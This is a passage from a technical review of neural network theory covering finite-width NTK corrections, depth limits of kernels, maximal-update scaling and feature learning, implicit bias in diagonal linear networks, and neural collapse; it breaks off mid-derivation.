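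Cortesi and colleagues then repeated the comparison with the same initial weights and order of training examples for every optimiser. In 11 of 12 comparisons, predictions from different optimisers differed 1.3 to 7.8 times as much as predictions from repeated runs with one optimiser. The exception was again Adam and Muon on the transformer. Predictions from different optimisers differed by 5% to 17% of the typical forecast error, although the sizes of the models' errors differed by less than 0.7%. When the researchers used the forecasts to choose portfolios, the amount of trading varied by up to 58%, while risk-adjusted returns before costs were similar.

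This is good evidence that networks with nearly the same error can differ by more than a change of random seed would explain, but it does not fully isolate the optimiser. Cortesi and colleagues tuned the learning rate and weight decay separately for each combination, so the objectives also differed slightly. Share-price fluctuations are also very noisy. Even the best neural networks did no better than simple linear regression, so many different functions could achieve almost the same error. On an image task with clean labels, the data constrain predictions on typical inputs much more tightly, which may be why Mingard and colleagues found such similar distributions of predicted classes.

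## What depth changes

The approximation theorem for wide networks holds the number of layers fixed as width grows. If depth goes to infinity after width, the NTK is still deterministic and constant during training, but it gradually loses information about the inputs as depth increases. If depth and width grow together in a fixed ratio, the NTK stays random and can change during training. The argument that the final function doesn't depend on the training objective assumes a constant NTK, so it can fail in this case.

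### The ratio of depth to width

Randomness builds up in a deep network because the signal passes through one random layer after another. In a ReLU network of width $n$ with standard initial weights, each layer multiplies the squared length of its input by a random factor. This factor is an average of $n$ independent terms, each equal to $2g^2$ if $g$ is positive and zero otherwise, where $g$ is a standard normal variable. The factor has mean 1 and variance $5/n$, so the mean of its square is $1+5/n$. The product of these factors over $L$ layers has a mean square of $(1+5/n)^L$, or about $e^{5L/n}$. At width 1,000, a single layer's factor has a standard deviation of about 7% of its mean, but the product over 1,000 layers has a standard deviation of about 12 times its mean.

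Hanin and Nica (2019), in *Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel*, prove that the kernel inherits these fluctuations:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[K(x,x)^2]}{\mathbb{E}[K(x,x)]^2}\asymp e^{5L/n},$$

where $\asymp$ means equal up to constant factors. If the layers have different widths, the sum of $1/n_\ell$ over the layers replaces $L/n$. One layer of 10 neurons therefore adds as much randomness as 100 layers of 1,000.

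Seleznova and Kutyniok (2022), in *Neural Tangent Kernel Beyond the Infinite-Width Limit*, turn these bounds into exact limits and allow other initial weight variances. Let the variance be $\sigma_w^2/n$. For ReLU networks, gradients shrink with depth if $\sigma_w^2$ is below 2 (the ordered phase) and grow if it is above 2 (the chaotic phase). The boundary, $\sigma_w^2=2$, is called the edge of chaos and is the standard choice. With $\lambda=L/n$, the ratio in the chaotic phase tends to

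$$\frac{e^{5\lambda}}{2\lambda}\left(1-\frac{1-e^{-4\lambda}}{4\lambda}\right).$$

A longer formula for the edge of chaos also depends on the number of input variables. For a network of width 1,000 with 1,000 input variables, the two formulas give these standard deviations for $K(x,x)$, as a percentage of its mean:

| Number of layers | Edge of chaos | Chaotic phase |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15% | 19% |
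| 100 | 51% | 67% |
| 500 | 171% | 243% |
| 1,000 | 471% | 742% |

In the ordered phase, the ratio of the standard deviation to the mean tends to zero. Seleznova and Kutyniok sampled 500 random initialisations for each of many networks, with widths from 100 to 500. The measured ratios followed the formulas closely when the networks were deep and wide enough.

A random kernel does not by itself make two objectives lead to different functions. Two runs that start from the same weights share the same kernel, however unusual it is, so the randomness mainly increases the differences between seeds. The objectives can separate if the kernel moves during training. For squared loss and one gradient step on a single example, Hanin and Nica show that the kernel's average relative change, per unit of learning rate, is

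$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[\Delta K(x,x)]}{\mathbb{E}[K(x,x)]}\asymp\frac{L^2}{n\,n_0}\,e^{5L/n},$$

where $n_0$ is the number of input variables. At fixed depth, this shrinks as $1/n$, in line with the theory of wide networks. At width 1,000, going from 10 layers to 100 multiplies it by about 157.

Seleznova and Kutyniok show that, as depth and width grow in a fixed ratio, the kernel's relative change in the first training step grows without limit in the chaotic phase but shrinks to zero in the ordered phase. They conclude that deep networks can follow NTK theory only in the ordered phase. Even in that phase, their theorem covers only the first step. When they trained 20-layer networks of width 300 on MNIST with Adam, the kernel changed in every phase, and its values rose for pairs of images from the same class relative to pairs from different classes.

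Hanin and Nica note that gradient training of fully connected networks is also numerically unstable unless the ratio of depth to width, $L/n$, is fairly small, and that convolutional networks are typically much wider than they are deep. They conjecture that networks with a small but non-zero ratio can train stably while their kernels still adapt a little to the data.

### What repeated layers do to the kernel

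A drawback of the ordered phase is that its kernel is stable largely because it hardly depends on the input. For example, suppose $\sigma_w^2=1$ and the network has 20 layers, a width of 200 and an input of squared length 200. On average, the gradients with respect to the biases contribute 2 to $K(x,x)$, and those with respect to the weights contribute only about 0.008. Nearly all of the bias contribution comes from the last few layers, where different inputs produce almost the same gradients.

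The effect of repeated layers is easiest to see when the width goes to infinity first. In a ReLU network without biases, two perpendicular inputs have representations with a correlation of 0.32 after one layer, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three. The correlation then approaches 1. With other nonlinearities, the outcome depends on the initial weight variance. Xiao, Pennington and Schoenholz (2019), in *Disentangling Trainability and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, work this out for tanh and similar functions. Their results for fully connected networks with $N$ training inputs are:

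| Phase | Kernel between different inputs | Condition number of $K(X,X)$ | Predictions at new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered | Approaches that of an input with itself | Grows exponentially with depth | Stay informative |
| Edge of chaos | Settles at a fixed fraction of it | Approaches $(N+2)/2$ | Shrink as $1/L$ |
| Chaotic | Becomes negligible beside it | Approaches 1 | Shrink exponentially |

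The condition number is the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest. Gradient descent takes longer to fit the slowest part of the targets when this number is large. Deep networks in the chaotic phase therefore fit their training data easily but predict almost nothing on other inputs. Those in the ordered phase could generalise but become extremely slow to train.

Two training inputs are enough to show how this affects the inverse kernel matrix. Let the kernel be 1 between each input and itself, $r$ between the two training inputs, and $s_1$ and $s_2$ between them and a new input $x$. If the fitted outputs are $(1,-1)$ and the initial function is zero, the output at $x$ is

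$$f(x)=\frac{s_1-s_2}{1-r}.$$

The running example has $r=0.5$, $s_1=0.8$ and $s_2=0.6$, which give an output of 0.40. In the ordered phase, depth pushes all three values towards 1. With $r=0.99$, $s_1=0.996$ and $s_2=0.992$, the output is still 0.40, but training under squared loss takes 50 times as long to reach it. A penalty of $\beta=0.125$ on the squared distance from the initial weights gave an output of 0.32 in the original example, but gives 0.03 here. Depth can therefore make two objectives that would agree after unlimited training differ for much longer, and it gives small penalties a larger effect.

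In the chaotic phase, $r$, $s_1$ and $s_2$ all approach zero relative to the diagonal, and so do the coefficients $c(x)$, which determine how much the fitted outputs affect the output at $x$. The difference between the outputs at $x$ under two objectives, $c(x)\cdot(z_A-z_B)$, also vanishes. This agreement has little value, because training under either objective barely changes the output at $x$.

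For ReLU networks at the edge of chaos, *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi, 2025) proves that the kernel between any two different inputs on a sphere, scaled so that $K(x,x)=1$, approaches an intermediate value of ¼ as the depth $L$ grows. The error is of order $1/L$. The kernel averages contributions from all the layers. For different inputs, later layers multiply layer $\ell$'s contribution by about $(\ell/L)^3$, and the average of this factor over the layers approaches ¼.

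The limiting kernel matrix has 1 on the diagonal and ¼ everywhere else. Inverting it gives every training example the same coefficient, $1/(N+3)$, so the trained network's output at any new input is $\sum_i z_i/(N+3)$. Networks trained under two objectives therefore differ by the same amount at every new input. For large $N$, this amount is roughly the average difference between their fitted outputs $z_i$.

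St-Arnaud and colleagues argue that a deep kernel can still give useful predictions if training stops early and the depth grows slowly enough with the dataset. The depth must stay below a multiple of $1/\sqrt{1-\rho}$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between two training inputs after one layer, so the kernel can be very deep only if some inputs are nearly identical. In their example of about a billion inputs spread evenly over a sphere in 128 dimensions, $1/\sqrt{1-\rho}$ is only about 2 for the closest pair. The theorem does not specify the multiple, so it is not a practical rule for choosing depth.

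The kernel regime may not exclude feature learning. In ReLU networks with two hidden layers, trained on text, the last hidden layer moved by an average distance of 4.9 at width 10,000 and 10.6 at width 30,000. Movement spread over many neurons is compatible with a constant kernel. But the largest change in any single neuron also rose, from 0.10 to 0.14, when in the kernel regime it should shrink with width, so these networks may not have been close to that regime.

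### Three limiting classifiers

A classifier needs only the sign of its output, which can stay informative even as the output shrinks to zero. Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Uhler (2022), in *Wide and Deep Neural Networks Achieve Optimality for Classification*, use this to describe what infinitely wide networks predict as their depth goes to infinity. They consider fully connected networks without biases, trained to convergence from a zero initial function on unit-length inputs with no negative coordinates. For a nonlinearity $\sigma$ and a standard normal variable $g$, the limit depends mainly on two averages, $A=\mathbb{E}[\sigma(g)]$ and $A'=\mathbb{E}[\sigma'(g)]$:

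| Condition | Limiting classifier | Example of $\sigma(u)$ |
|---|---|---|
| $A=0$, $A'=0$ | Nearest neighbour | $(u^2-1)/\sqrt2$ |
| $A=0$, $A'\ne0$ | Singular kernel | $(u^3+(\sqrt6-3)u)/\sqrt{12}$ |
| $A\ne0$ | Majority vote | ReLU |

A nearest-neighbour classifier copies the label of the closest training example, while a majority-vote classifier gives every new input the most common label in the training set. Radhakrishnan and colleagues prove the majority-vote result in the ordered and chaotic phases and, at the edge of chaos, for ReLU and the other activation functions that researchers have analysed. It is not yet known whether the result holds for every activation function at the edge of chaos.

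Radhakrishnan and colleagues' result for the ordered phase seems to contradict Xiao and colleagues, who found that predictions stay informative. The results differ because Radhakrishnan and colleagues use a small ridge penalty and remove it only after the depth has gone to infinity. In the two-input formula, the penalty adds a constant to $1-r$. As $r$ approaches 1, that constant dominates, and the difference between $s_1$ and $s_2$ disappears from the prediction.

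A singular-kernel classifier lets all the training examples vote, with much more weight for close ones:

$$\operatorname{sign}\sum_i y_i\,\frac{R(\|x-x_i\|)}{\|x-x_i\|^\alpha},\qquad \alpha=-\frac{2\log (A')^2}{\log B'}.$$

Here $R$ is a bounded function that stays positive near zero, and $B'=\mathbb{E}[\sigma'(g)^2]$. If $\alpha$ equals the dimension of the data, the classifier's error rate approaches the lowest possible rate as the number of examples goes to infinity. The cubic function in the table has $(A')^2=\tfrac12$ and $B'=2$, so $\alpha=2$ and the resulting classifier is optimal for two-dimensional data.

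This optimality matters little in practice. Convergence can be logarithmically slow in the number of examples, and the required nonlinearity becomes extreme in high dimensions. For data with 3,000 dimensions, the general formula of Radhakrishnan and colleagues gives the linear term a coefficient of $2^{-750}$. In ordinary computer arithmetic, a coefficient this small makes the result the same as the nearest-neighbour function in the table.

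### When two objectives agree on these classifiers

If two objectives give every training example a score with the correct sign, they lead to the same nearest-neighbour classifier, whatever the sizes of the scores. In a majority vote, the sizes matter. With three positive examples and two negative ones, scores of $\pm1$ add up to 1, so every new input gets a positive label. Changing the negative scores to −2 makes the sum −1, so every new input gets a negative label. A singular-kernel classifier is less sensitive to these sizes, because changing them mostly affects inputs where the weighted votes are nearly tied.

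Depth also brings squared loss and cross-entropy together. In a linearised network that starts from zero, the two losses lead to the same predicted classes if each entry of $K^{-1}y$ has the same sign as its label. For the limiting ReLU kernel,

$$(K^{-1}y)_i=\frac43\left(y_i-\frac{\sum_j y_j}{N+3}\right).$$

The sum of $N$ labels of $\pm1$ has absolute value at most $N$, so the fraction is always smaller than 1 and cannot change the sign. For any fixed set of distinct inputs on the sphere, no two of which are exact opposites, the two losses therefore give the same predicted class everywhere when the ReLU kernel is deep enough. For the nonlinearities with $A=0$, the scaled kernel matrix approaches the identity, and the condition holds for the same reason. With ReLU, however, the shared classifier is close to a majority vote when one class is more common.

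### Deep and shallow kernels at ordinary depths

Networks with a handful of layers are far from these limits. Bietti and Bach (2020), in *Deep Equals Shallow for ReLU Networks in Kernel Regimes*, show that for fully connected ReLU networks of any fixed depth, the kernel defines essentially the same function space. They split functions on a sphere into components of increasing frequency $k$. The kernel's eigenvalue at each frequency measures how cheaply, in terms of the norm, a function can include that component. For inputs in $d$ dimensions and a network with $L\ge3$ layers, the eigenvalues follow

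$$\mu_k\sim C(d,L)\,k^{-d}.$$

Depth changes only the constant $C$, which can also differ between even and odd frequencies. A two-layer network has the same rate of decay but, without biases, lacks some even or odd components. A small change to the kernel restores them.

The decay rate depends on how the kernel falls when two inputs move slightly apart. If their inner product is $1-t$, the scaled kernel drops from 1 by an amount roughly proportional to $L\sqrt t$. Adding layers makes the drop steeper but keeps its square-root shape. At extreme depth, the kernel falls so steeply that it reaches its plateau of ¼ at every new input.

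Bietti and Bach tested the kernels by ridge regression on 50,000 images. As depth increased from two layers to five, the NTK's accuracy stayed between 98.46% and 98.53% on MNIST and between 90.50% and 90.65% on Fashion-MNIST. Deep and shallow networks with the same function space can still learn different functions, because the constants change the norm, so the minimum-norm interpolator generally changes with depth. The decay rate does change with depth when a step function replaces ReLU, and the theorem does not cover convolutional networks.

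### Shortcut connections

Residual networks slow the loss of information by adding each layer's input to its output. If each layer's own contribution is scaled by $1/\sqrt L$, where $L$ is the number of layers, then in the infinite-width limit the correlation between two perpendicular inputs is about 0.25 after many ReLU layers, instead of approaching 1.

In *Depth-induced NTK*, Tian, Liang and colleagues (2025) study a different kind of shortcut, which connects $K$ regularly spaced hidden layers directly to the output. They define a new kernel from the gradients at those layers and conclude that it approaches a Gaussian distribution as $K$ goes to infinity. One step of the proof rests on a conjecture. The proof also assumes that every weight matrix shrinks the vectors it multiplies, but a square matrix with the usual initial variance for ReLU can stretch a vector by a factor of about 2.8.

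Tian and colleagues also prove that their kernel stays constant during training if the width grows faster than $K^2$. Under that condition, the ratio of depth to width still goes to zero if the spacing between shortcuts is fixed. A constant depth-induced kernel also would not be enough to show that the learned function does not depend on the objective, because it is not the kernel that determines how the outputs change during training. That kernel is the ordinary NTK, whereas Tian and colleagues multiply the gradients by weight matrices before taking inner products.

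In their experiments, the average change in the kernel over 20 passes through the data fell from 0.019 with 5 shortcuts to 0.004 with 15. The width also rose from 25 to 225, which could explain the drop. In a separate test, they classified small samples of images using kernels from narrow, deep networks. At initialisation, these kernels were less accurate than those from a wide network with one hidden layer. After training, they were about as accurate on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and clearly better on CIFAR-10, so the kernels must have changed. These networks had 25 shortcuts and a width of only 20, far too narrow for the theorem to apply.

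## Wide networks that learn features

Wider networks approach the kernel regime only under the usual scaling of weights and learning rates. Under other scalings, the neurons keep changing during training at any width. The NTK then changes too, so the five-premise argument no longer applies, and the objective can affect which interpolator the network reaches.

### An exact definition of feature learning

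A network's features for an input $x$ are the values $h_t(x)$ of its last hidden layer after $t$ training steps. Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, measure how far they move by the root mean squared change per neuron,

$$\frac{\|h_t(x)-h_0(x)\|}{\sqrt m}\approx m^{-r},$$

where $m$ is the width. A scaling admits feature learning if, for some loss, training data, number of steps and input, this change does not shrink to zero as $m$ grows, which means that $r=0$. Yang and Hu also prove that $r=0$ exactly when the inner products $h_t(x)\cdot h_t(x')/m$ can change in the limit. The features therefore do more than rotate together, which would leave every inner product the same.

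Under the NTK scaling, $r=\tfrac12$, because the neurons, like the individual weights, need to change by only about $1/\sqrt m$. If the output weights start at order $1/m$ instead of $1/\sqrt m$, each neuron has to change by about 1 to have the same effect on the output.

### Three ways to scale a network

Yang and Hu's own scaling is the maximal-update parametrisation (muP), which lets every layer change as much as possible without any value growing to infinity with width. An older alternative, the mean-field scaling, divides every weighted sum after the first layer by $m$. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Global Convergence and Rich Feature Learning in L-Layer Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, list how the initial variance of the weights and the learning rate depend on width in each case:

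| Variance; learning rate | NTK | Mean-field | muP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input weights | $1$; $1$ | $1$; $m$ | $1$; $m$ |
| Hidden weights | $1/m$; $1/m$ | $1/m^2$; $1$ | $1/m$; $1$ |
| Output weights | $1/m$; $1/m$ | $1/m^2$; $1/m$ | $1/m^2$; $1/m$ |

With one hidden layer there are no hidden-to-hidden weights, so muP and the mean-field scaling coincide. In deeper networks, the mean-field scaling makes hidden weights so small that a sum of $m$ random terms is of order $1/\sqrt m$, and the signal disappears as the network widens. According to Chen and colleagues, in the infinite-width limit, mean-field networks with more than four layers start at a point where the gradient is zero. *Training Integrable Parameterizations of Deep Neural Networks in the Infinite-Width Limit* (2021) identifies a case in which such networks escape this point and learn features in every layer after the first gradient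 step. muP avoids the problem by keeping the usual variance in the hidden layers and shrinking only the output weights.

Yang and Hu prove that, for a large family of scalings, if a network's values stay bounded and its function changes at all, its infinite-width limit either learns features or follows gradient descent with a fixed kernel, but never both. PyTorch's default scaling falls in the fixed-kernel group because its learning rate has to shrink as $1/m$ to keep training stable. The theorem holds the number of training steps fixed as the width grows and assumes tanh or a smoothed ReLU, and it can fail for linear networks. For example, if only the first layer of a one-hidden-layer linear network trains, its features change but its kernel does not.

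In a feature-learning limit, the initial function is zero and the trained function is deterministic, so networks with different random seeds learn the same function at infinite width. The kernel regime requires centring or averaging to achieve this.

### Why the path starts to matter

Let $g_i(t)=\partial\mathcal C/\partial f(x_i)$ be the gradient of the objective with respect to the output on training example $i$. Adding up the exact equation for the outputs over a training run gives

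$$f_T(x)=f_0(x)-\sum_i\int_0^T K_t(x,x_i)\,g_i(t)\,dt.$$

If the kernel is constant, it comes out of the integral, and the output at $x$ depends only on the total of each $g_i$. The fitted outputs then determine those totals. If the kernel changes, the output also depends on when each $g_i$ was large. Networks trained under two different objectives can fit the examples in different orders, so their kernels can change differently and they can learn different functions.

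A model with three weights is enough to see this:

$$f(x)=w_1x_1+(w_2+w_1w_3)\,x_2+w_3x_3.$$

Suppose all the weights start at zero and the training inputs are $A=(1,0,0)$ and $B=(0,1,0)$, both with target 1. The kernel between $B$ and a new input $C=(0,0,1)$ is $w_1$, which is also the model's output at $A$. Fitting $B$ therefore affects the output at $C$ only to the extent that the model has already fitted $A$. Under gradient flow with a weighted squared loss, the outputs at $C$ are:

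| Example weights | Output at $A$ and $B$ | Output at $C$ | Output at $C$, linearised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly all on $A$ | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Equal | 1 | 0.28 | 0 |
| Nearly all on $B$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |

All three runs start from the same parameters and fit both targets exactly. In the linearised model, the example weights do not affect the learned function, as the theory of wide networks predicts. In the full model, they change which interpolating function the network learns, even though both weights are positive and training runs to convergence.

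Yang and Hu also point out that the current function determines the next training step in the kernel regime, but not in a feature-learning network. For example, a ReLU network under muP starts from the zero function, and an ordinary training step changes it. After a run with far too large a learning rate, the same network can have every neuron stuck at zero. It then computes the zero function again, but the next step changes nothing.

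### A special case where the example weights still drop out

The diagonal linear network learns features, yet its final function does not depend on how the objective weights the examples. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, analyse the version

$$f(x)=\sum_j\beta_jx_j,\qquad \beta_j=u_j^2-v_j^2,$$

where every $u_j$ and $v_j$ starts at the same value $\alpha$, so the initial function is zero. They derive its final weights for ordinary squared loss. The same steps work with positive example weights $q_i$. Let $r_i=f(x_i)-y_i$ be the error on example $i$, and let the loss be $\tfrac12\sum_iq_ir_i^2$. Gradient flow gives

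$$\frac{du_j}{dt}=-2u_j\sum_iq_ir_ix_{ij},\qquad \frac{dv_j}{dt}=2v_j\sum_iq_ir_ix_{ij}.$$

Each weight grows or shrinks in proportion to its own size, so the solutions are exponentials. With the accumulated errors $s_i=-\int_0^tq_ir_i\,d\tau$, they are

$$u_j=\alpha\,e^{2\sum_ix_{ij}s_i},\qquad v_j=\alpha\,e^{-2\sum_ix_{ij}s_i},\qquad \beta_j=2\alpha^2\sinh\Big(4\sum_ix_{ij}s_i\Big).$$

The example weights appear only inside the numbers $s_i$. If training reaches zero error, the $N$ conditions $f(x_i)=y_i$ become $N$ equations for these $N$ numbers. The left-hand sides of the equations are the partial derivatives of

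$$\frac{\alpha^2}{2}\sum_j\cosh\Big(4\sum_ix_{ij}s_i\Big),$$

which is strictly convex when the training inputs are linearly independent. The equations therefore have only one solution. Different example weights change the path and the speed of training, but the accumulated errors, and so the final function, come out the same. The argument still holds if the weights vary during training. Labarrière, Molinari and colleagues (2024), in *Optimization Insights into Deep Diagonal Linear Networks*, set out the derivation for any loss that depends only on the errors, so a fourth-power loss would also lead to this interpolator if it reached zero error.

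The size of the initial weights, however, does affect the result. For one training point with features $(2,1)$ and target 1, solving the equation gives:

| Initial weights $\alpha$ | Final $(\beta_1,\beta_2)$ | Output at $(-1,1.5)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $(0.400,\,0.200)$ | −0.10 |
| 1 | $(0.400,\,0.199)$ | −0.10 |
| 0.1 | $(0.467,\,0.067)$ | −0.37 |
| 0.01 | $(0.496,\,0.007)$ | −0.49 |

With large initial weights, training finds the interpolator with the smallest Euclidean norm, $(0.4,0.2)$, as in the kernel regime. With very small initial weights, it ends close to $(0.5,0)$, the interpolator with the smallest sum of absolute weights. The kernel is $4\sum_j(u_j^2+v_j^2)\,x_jx_j'$, and at $\alpha=0.1$ training multiplies the first feature's coefficient by about 23 and the second's by 3.5.

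Woodworth and colleagues show that the small-weight solution can generalise from far less data than the large-weight solution. When only a few features matter, say $k$ out of $d$, the small-weight solution needs a number of examples proportional to $k \log d$, while the large-weight solution needs a number proportional to $d$. Getting very close to the small-weight limit can require exponentially small initial weights in this two-layer model, but the requirement is much milder with three or more layers.

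### How far the special case extends

The product $u_jv_j$ stays at $\alpha^2$ throughout training, so $u_j^2+v_j^2=\sqrt{\beta_j^2+4\alpha^4}$. The kernel changes during training, but the current function determines it, whatever path training took. In the three-weight model, the training outputs do not determine the kernel.

*Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Reparametrized Models* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) turns this into a general condition. A model is commuting if following the gradients of any two effective weights, one after the other, leads to the same parameters in either order. Gradient flow on such a model is equivalent to mirror flow on the effective weights. The mirror potential depends on the model and its starting weights but not on the loss, even if the loss changes partway through training. For the diagonal network, this potential is the hyperbolic entropy from the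 theory of optimisers. In the three-weight model, which is not commuting, raising the output at $A$ and then at $B$ increases $w_3$, but the opposite order leaves it at zero.

Labarrière and colleagues extend the result to diagonal networks with any number of layers. Each effective weight is a product of one weight per layer, and the theorem requires that one weight in each product start out smaller in absolute value than the others. Random initial weights almost always satisfy this. The potential exists, but nobody has an explicit formula for it under such general starting weights. Ordinary networks mix their neurons through full weight matrices and nonlinear functions, so there is no general reason to expect these networks to commute.

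Squared loss and cross-entropy are not equivalent even for the diagonal network. With hard labels, the accumulated errors under cross-entropy grow without limit, and in the example the ratio $\beta_1/\beta_2=2\cosh(4s)$ grows with them. *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification* (2020) concludes that sufficiently long training for classification leads to the small-weight solution even from large initial weights. Under squared loss, a model with $\alpha=1$ gives the input $(-1,3)$ a score of about 0.2. Under logistic loss, that score turns negative once the score on the training point exceeds about 15.7, when the training loss is below $2\times10^{-7}$. With $\alpha=10$, the score on the training point would have to exceed 1,500, which no practical run would reach.

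### Agreement across widths

If feature-learning networks approach a limit as they widen, networks of different widths should learn similar functions. In *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) tested this under muP. They trained residual networks on ImageNet and CIFAR-5m, a set of five million images in the style of CIFAR-10. They also trained transformers on Wikipedia text (Wikitext-103) and web text (C4). Most of the training was online, meaning the network saw each example only once.

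For the first three datasets, Vyas and colleagues compared the score for the correct answer on individual test points, as well as the training loss. The root mean squared distance from the widest network's scores fell steadily with width. The distributions of neuron values, the inner products between features and the transformers' attention patterns also converged. How wide a network had to be depended on the task:

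| Task | Width at which networks nearly agree | Length of training |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-5m | 128 | One full pass |
| ImageNet | About 512 | Four passes with heavy image alterations |
| Wikitext-103 | About 4,000 | One full pass |

These widths are in the range engineers use. The agreement also depended on the scaling. On CIFAR-10, Vyas and colleagues matched muP and NTK-scaled networks at width 128 and then widened both. The muP networks approached their limit faster, while the NTK-scaled ones trained more slowly and performed worse as they got wider.

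On the harder tasks, narrow networks gradually fell behind wide ones as training continued. Part of the difference was random variation between seeds, which shrinks in proportion to $1/m$ and which averaging removes. But a single wide network still beat an average of many narrow ones, so narrow networks also differ systematically from wide ones.

Repeated passes over a fixed dataset caused further differences between widths. On 200,000 images from CIFAR-5m, the training losses of networks of different widths did not converge even among the widest, although their test performance did. With 50,000 images and half the labels noisy, test performance differed greatly between widths, and some averages of narrower networks beat averages of wider ones. Interpolators arise from repeated passes, since training on each example only once does not push a network to fit them all exactly. The best evidence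 for consistency therefore comes from single-pass training, which is not the kind of training that the theory of interpolators describes.

All these comparisons also keep the objective fixed as the width changes. They are evidence that each objective has a limiting function, but the limits could differ between objectives. Wide muP networks would be well suited to testing for such a difference, because they have little of the variation between seeds that might hide it.

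### Fitting the data does not settle the function

Chen and colleagues prove that infinitely wide muP networks can learn features and that any point where their training stops is a global minimum. Throughout training, the features of different training inputs remain linearly independent in every layer. If the weights stop changing, the loss gradient with respect to the network's output on every training input must therefore be zero. The theorem requires a smooth nonlinearity such as tanh or SiLU, and training inputs whose inner products are non-zero and differ in absolute value. It does not prove that training converges.

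For squared loss with any positive example weights, a zero gradient means that the fitted outputs equal the targets. The theorem thus establishes one of the five premises, that both objectives reach the same fitted outputs, but it does not determine the outputs on other inputs. In the three-weight model, every run reaches a global minimum, but the learned functions still differ. Cross-entropy with hard labels never has a zero gradient at finite scores, so training with it cannot stop in the theorem's sense.

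Chen and colleagues ran a small experiment on networks with three hidden layers, using ten CIFAR-10 images and widths from 8 to 4,096. Of the four scalings they compared, only muP produced features that both changed substantially and stayed diverse as width grew. The mean-field features changed but became increasingly alike.

### The strength of feature learning

At any given width, one can also adjust how much a network's features change. Atanasov, Meterez and colleagues (2024), in *The Optimization Landscape of SGD Across the Feature Learning Strength*, divide a muP network's output by a constant $\gamma$. A large $\gamma$ forces the weights to move further to reach the same targets. Their simplest model is a chain of $L$ equal weights with output $(w^L-1)/\gamma$, which starts at $w=1$ and has target 1. It ends at

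$$w=(1+\gamma)^{1/L}.$$

With five layers, $\gamma=0.01$ changes the weight by only 0.2%, while $\gamma=1{,}000$ roughly quadruples it. The relative sizes of the layers' initial weights also matter. *Get rich quick* (2024) reports that unequal sizes tend to produce lazy training in two-layer linear networks, but can also speed up feature learning in nonlinear networks.

Atanasov and colleagues varied $\gamma$ from $10^{-5}$ to $10^5$ in fully connected, convolutional and residual networks and in vision transformers, all with online training. They compared pairs of networks by the output each gave for the correct class on test images. Networks with small $\gamma$ agreed almost perfectly with one another, and those with large $\gamma$ agreed strongly by the end of training, but the two groups did not agree substantially with each other. Rescaling a network's output can therefore lead to a clearly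 different function, even when the loss and the data stay the same.

Strong feature learning gave equal or better accuracy if training continued long enough. Stopping too early could hide this, because the loss plateaus for a long time when $\gamma$ is large. Atanasov and colleagues note that earlier studies with repeated data found that strong feature learning lowered accuracy. On some tasks, strong feature learning has a large advantage. *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (2025) trained networks to judge whether two symbols were the same or different. Lazy networks needed far more training symbols, and their performance depended much more on the number of input variables.

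During the plateau, the features already align with the labels, so the changes of objective that matter most may be those that alter the gradients at this stage. While the outputs are close to zero, the gradient with respect to the output $f$ on an example with label $y=\pm1$ is about $-y$ under the loss $\tfrac12(f-y)^2$ and $-y/2$ under logistic loss. These gradients are proportional, so both losses should initially change the features in the same direction. Example weights rescale each example's gradient separately, so they could change the features from the start. Atanasov and colleagues compared functions across values of $\gamma$, not across losses, so they did not test this.

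### Kernel predictions and practical networks

The kernel of an untrained network often does not predict well how the trained network will generalise. Chizat and colleagues' linearised image classifiers were far less accurate than the ordinary ones, though unfinished training complicated that comparison. Woodworth and colleagues trained networks with 5,000 hidden neurons on MNIST with cross-entropy, multiplying the initial weights by different values of $\alpha$. They avoided the problem of unfinished training because every network classified all the training images correctly. The test error was about 1.4% for $\alpha$ up to 2 but about 2.4% for $\alpha$ from 50 upwards, where the network should be in the kernel regime. Training only the output layer on random features gave a test error of 2.7%. The standard initial weights, $\alpha=1$, were just outside the kernel regime.

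The gap is wider when a task depends on learned features. Yang and Hu computed infinite-width limits for Word2Vec, a method that learns a vector for each word from the words around it. The feature-learning limit separated the vectors for American cities from those for states, while in the NTK limit these vectors were essentially random. It also beat the NTK limit on word analogies and on Omniglot, a test of recognising handwritten characters from a few examples.

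Defenders of kernel methods can reply that the initial kernel is the wrong one to use. Vyas and colleagues cite several studies in which the after-kernel, the NTK at the end of training, captures many properties of the learned function. In the diagonal network with $\alpha=0.1$, for example, the final weights are $(0.467,0.067)$. The after-kernel's minimum-norm interpolator, $(0.482,0.036)$, is much closer to these weights than the initial kernel's, $(0.400,0.200)$.

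This does not always work. In the three-weight model with nearly all the weight on $B$, the after-kernel predicts an output of 0.5 at $C$, but the model gives 0, as the initial kernel predicts. More importantly, an after-kernel already reflects the labels, the objective and the path of training, so although it can summarise what one network learned, it cannot predict whether another objective would have led to the same function. Finding out would require training under both objectives and comparing the resulting networks.

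## What different losses share on the training data

Another kind of result covers networks that learn features, which the five-premise argument does not cover. If a classifier keeps training long after it has fitted every example, its last layer approaches a simple geometric pattern, which is the same for several common losses. This pattern determines the network's scores on its training inputs, up to scale, but not its scores on other inputs.

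### Neural collapse

A classifier's last layer computes the class scores as $z=Wh(x)+b$. Here $h(x)$ is the vector of last-layer features for input $x$, and each row $w_k$ of the matrix $W$ belongs to one class. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, tracked these quantities after the training error had reached zero, while the cross-entropy loss was still falling. They used seven image datasets and three architectures, and found four tendencies that they call neural collapse:

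- The features of all training images in a class shrink towards their mean.
- The class means, measured from their common centre, become equally long and spread out at equal angles.
- Each row $w_k$ comes to point in the same direction as the mean of class $k$.
- The network ends up choosing the class whose mean is nearest to the image's features.

The angle follows from the symmetry. Let $u_1,\dots,u_K$ be the centred class means of $K$ classes, scaled to length 1. They sum to zero, so if every pair has the same cosine, the squared length of the sum is $K+K(K-1)\cos\theta=0$, which gives

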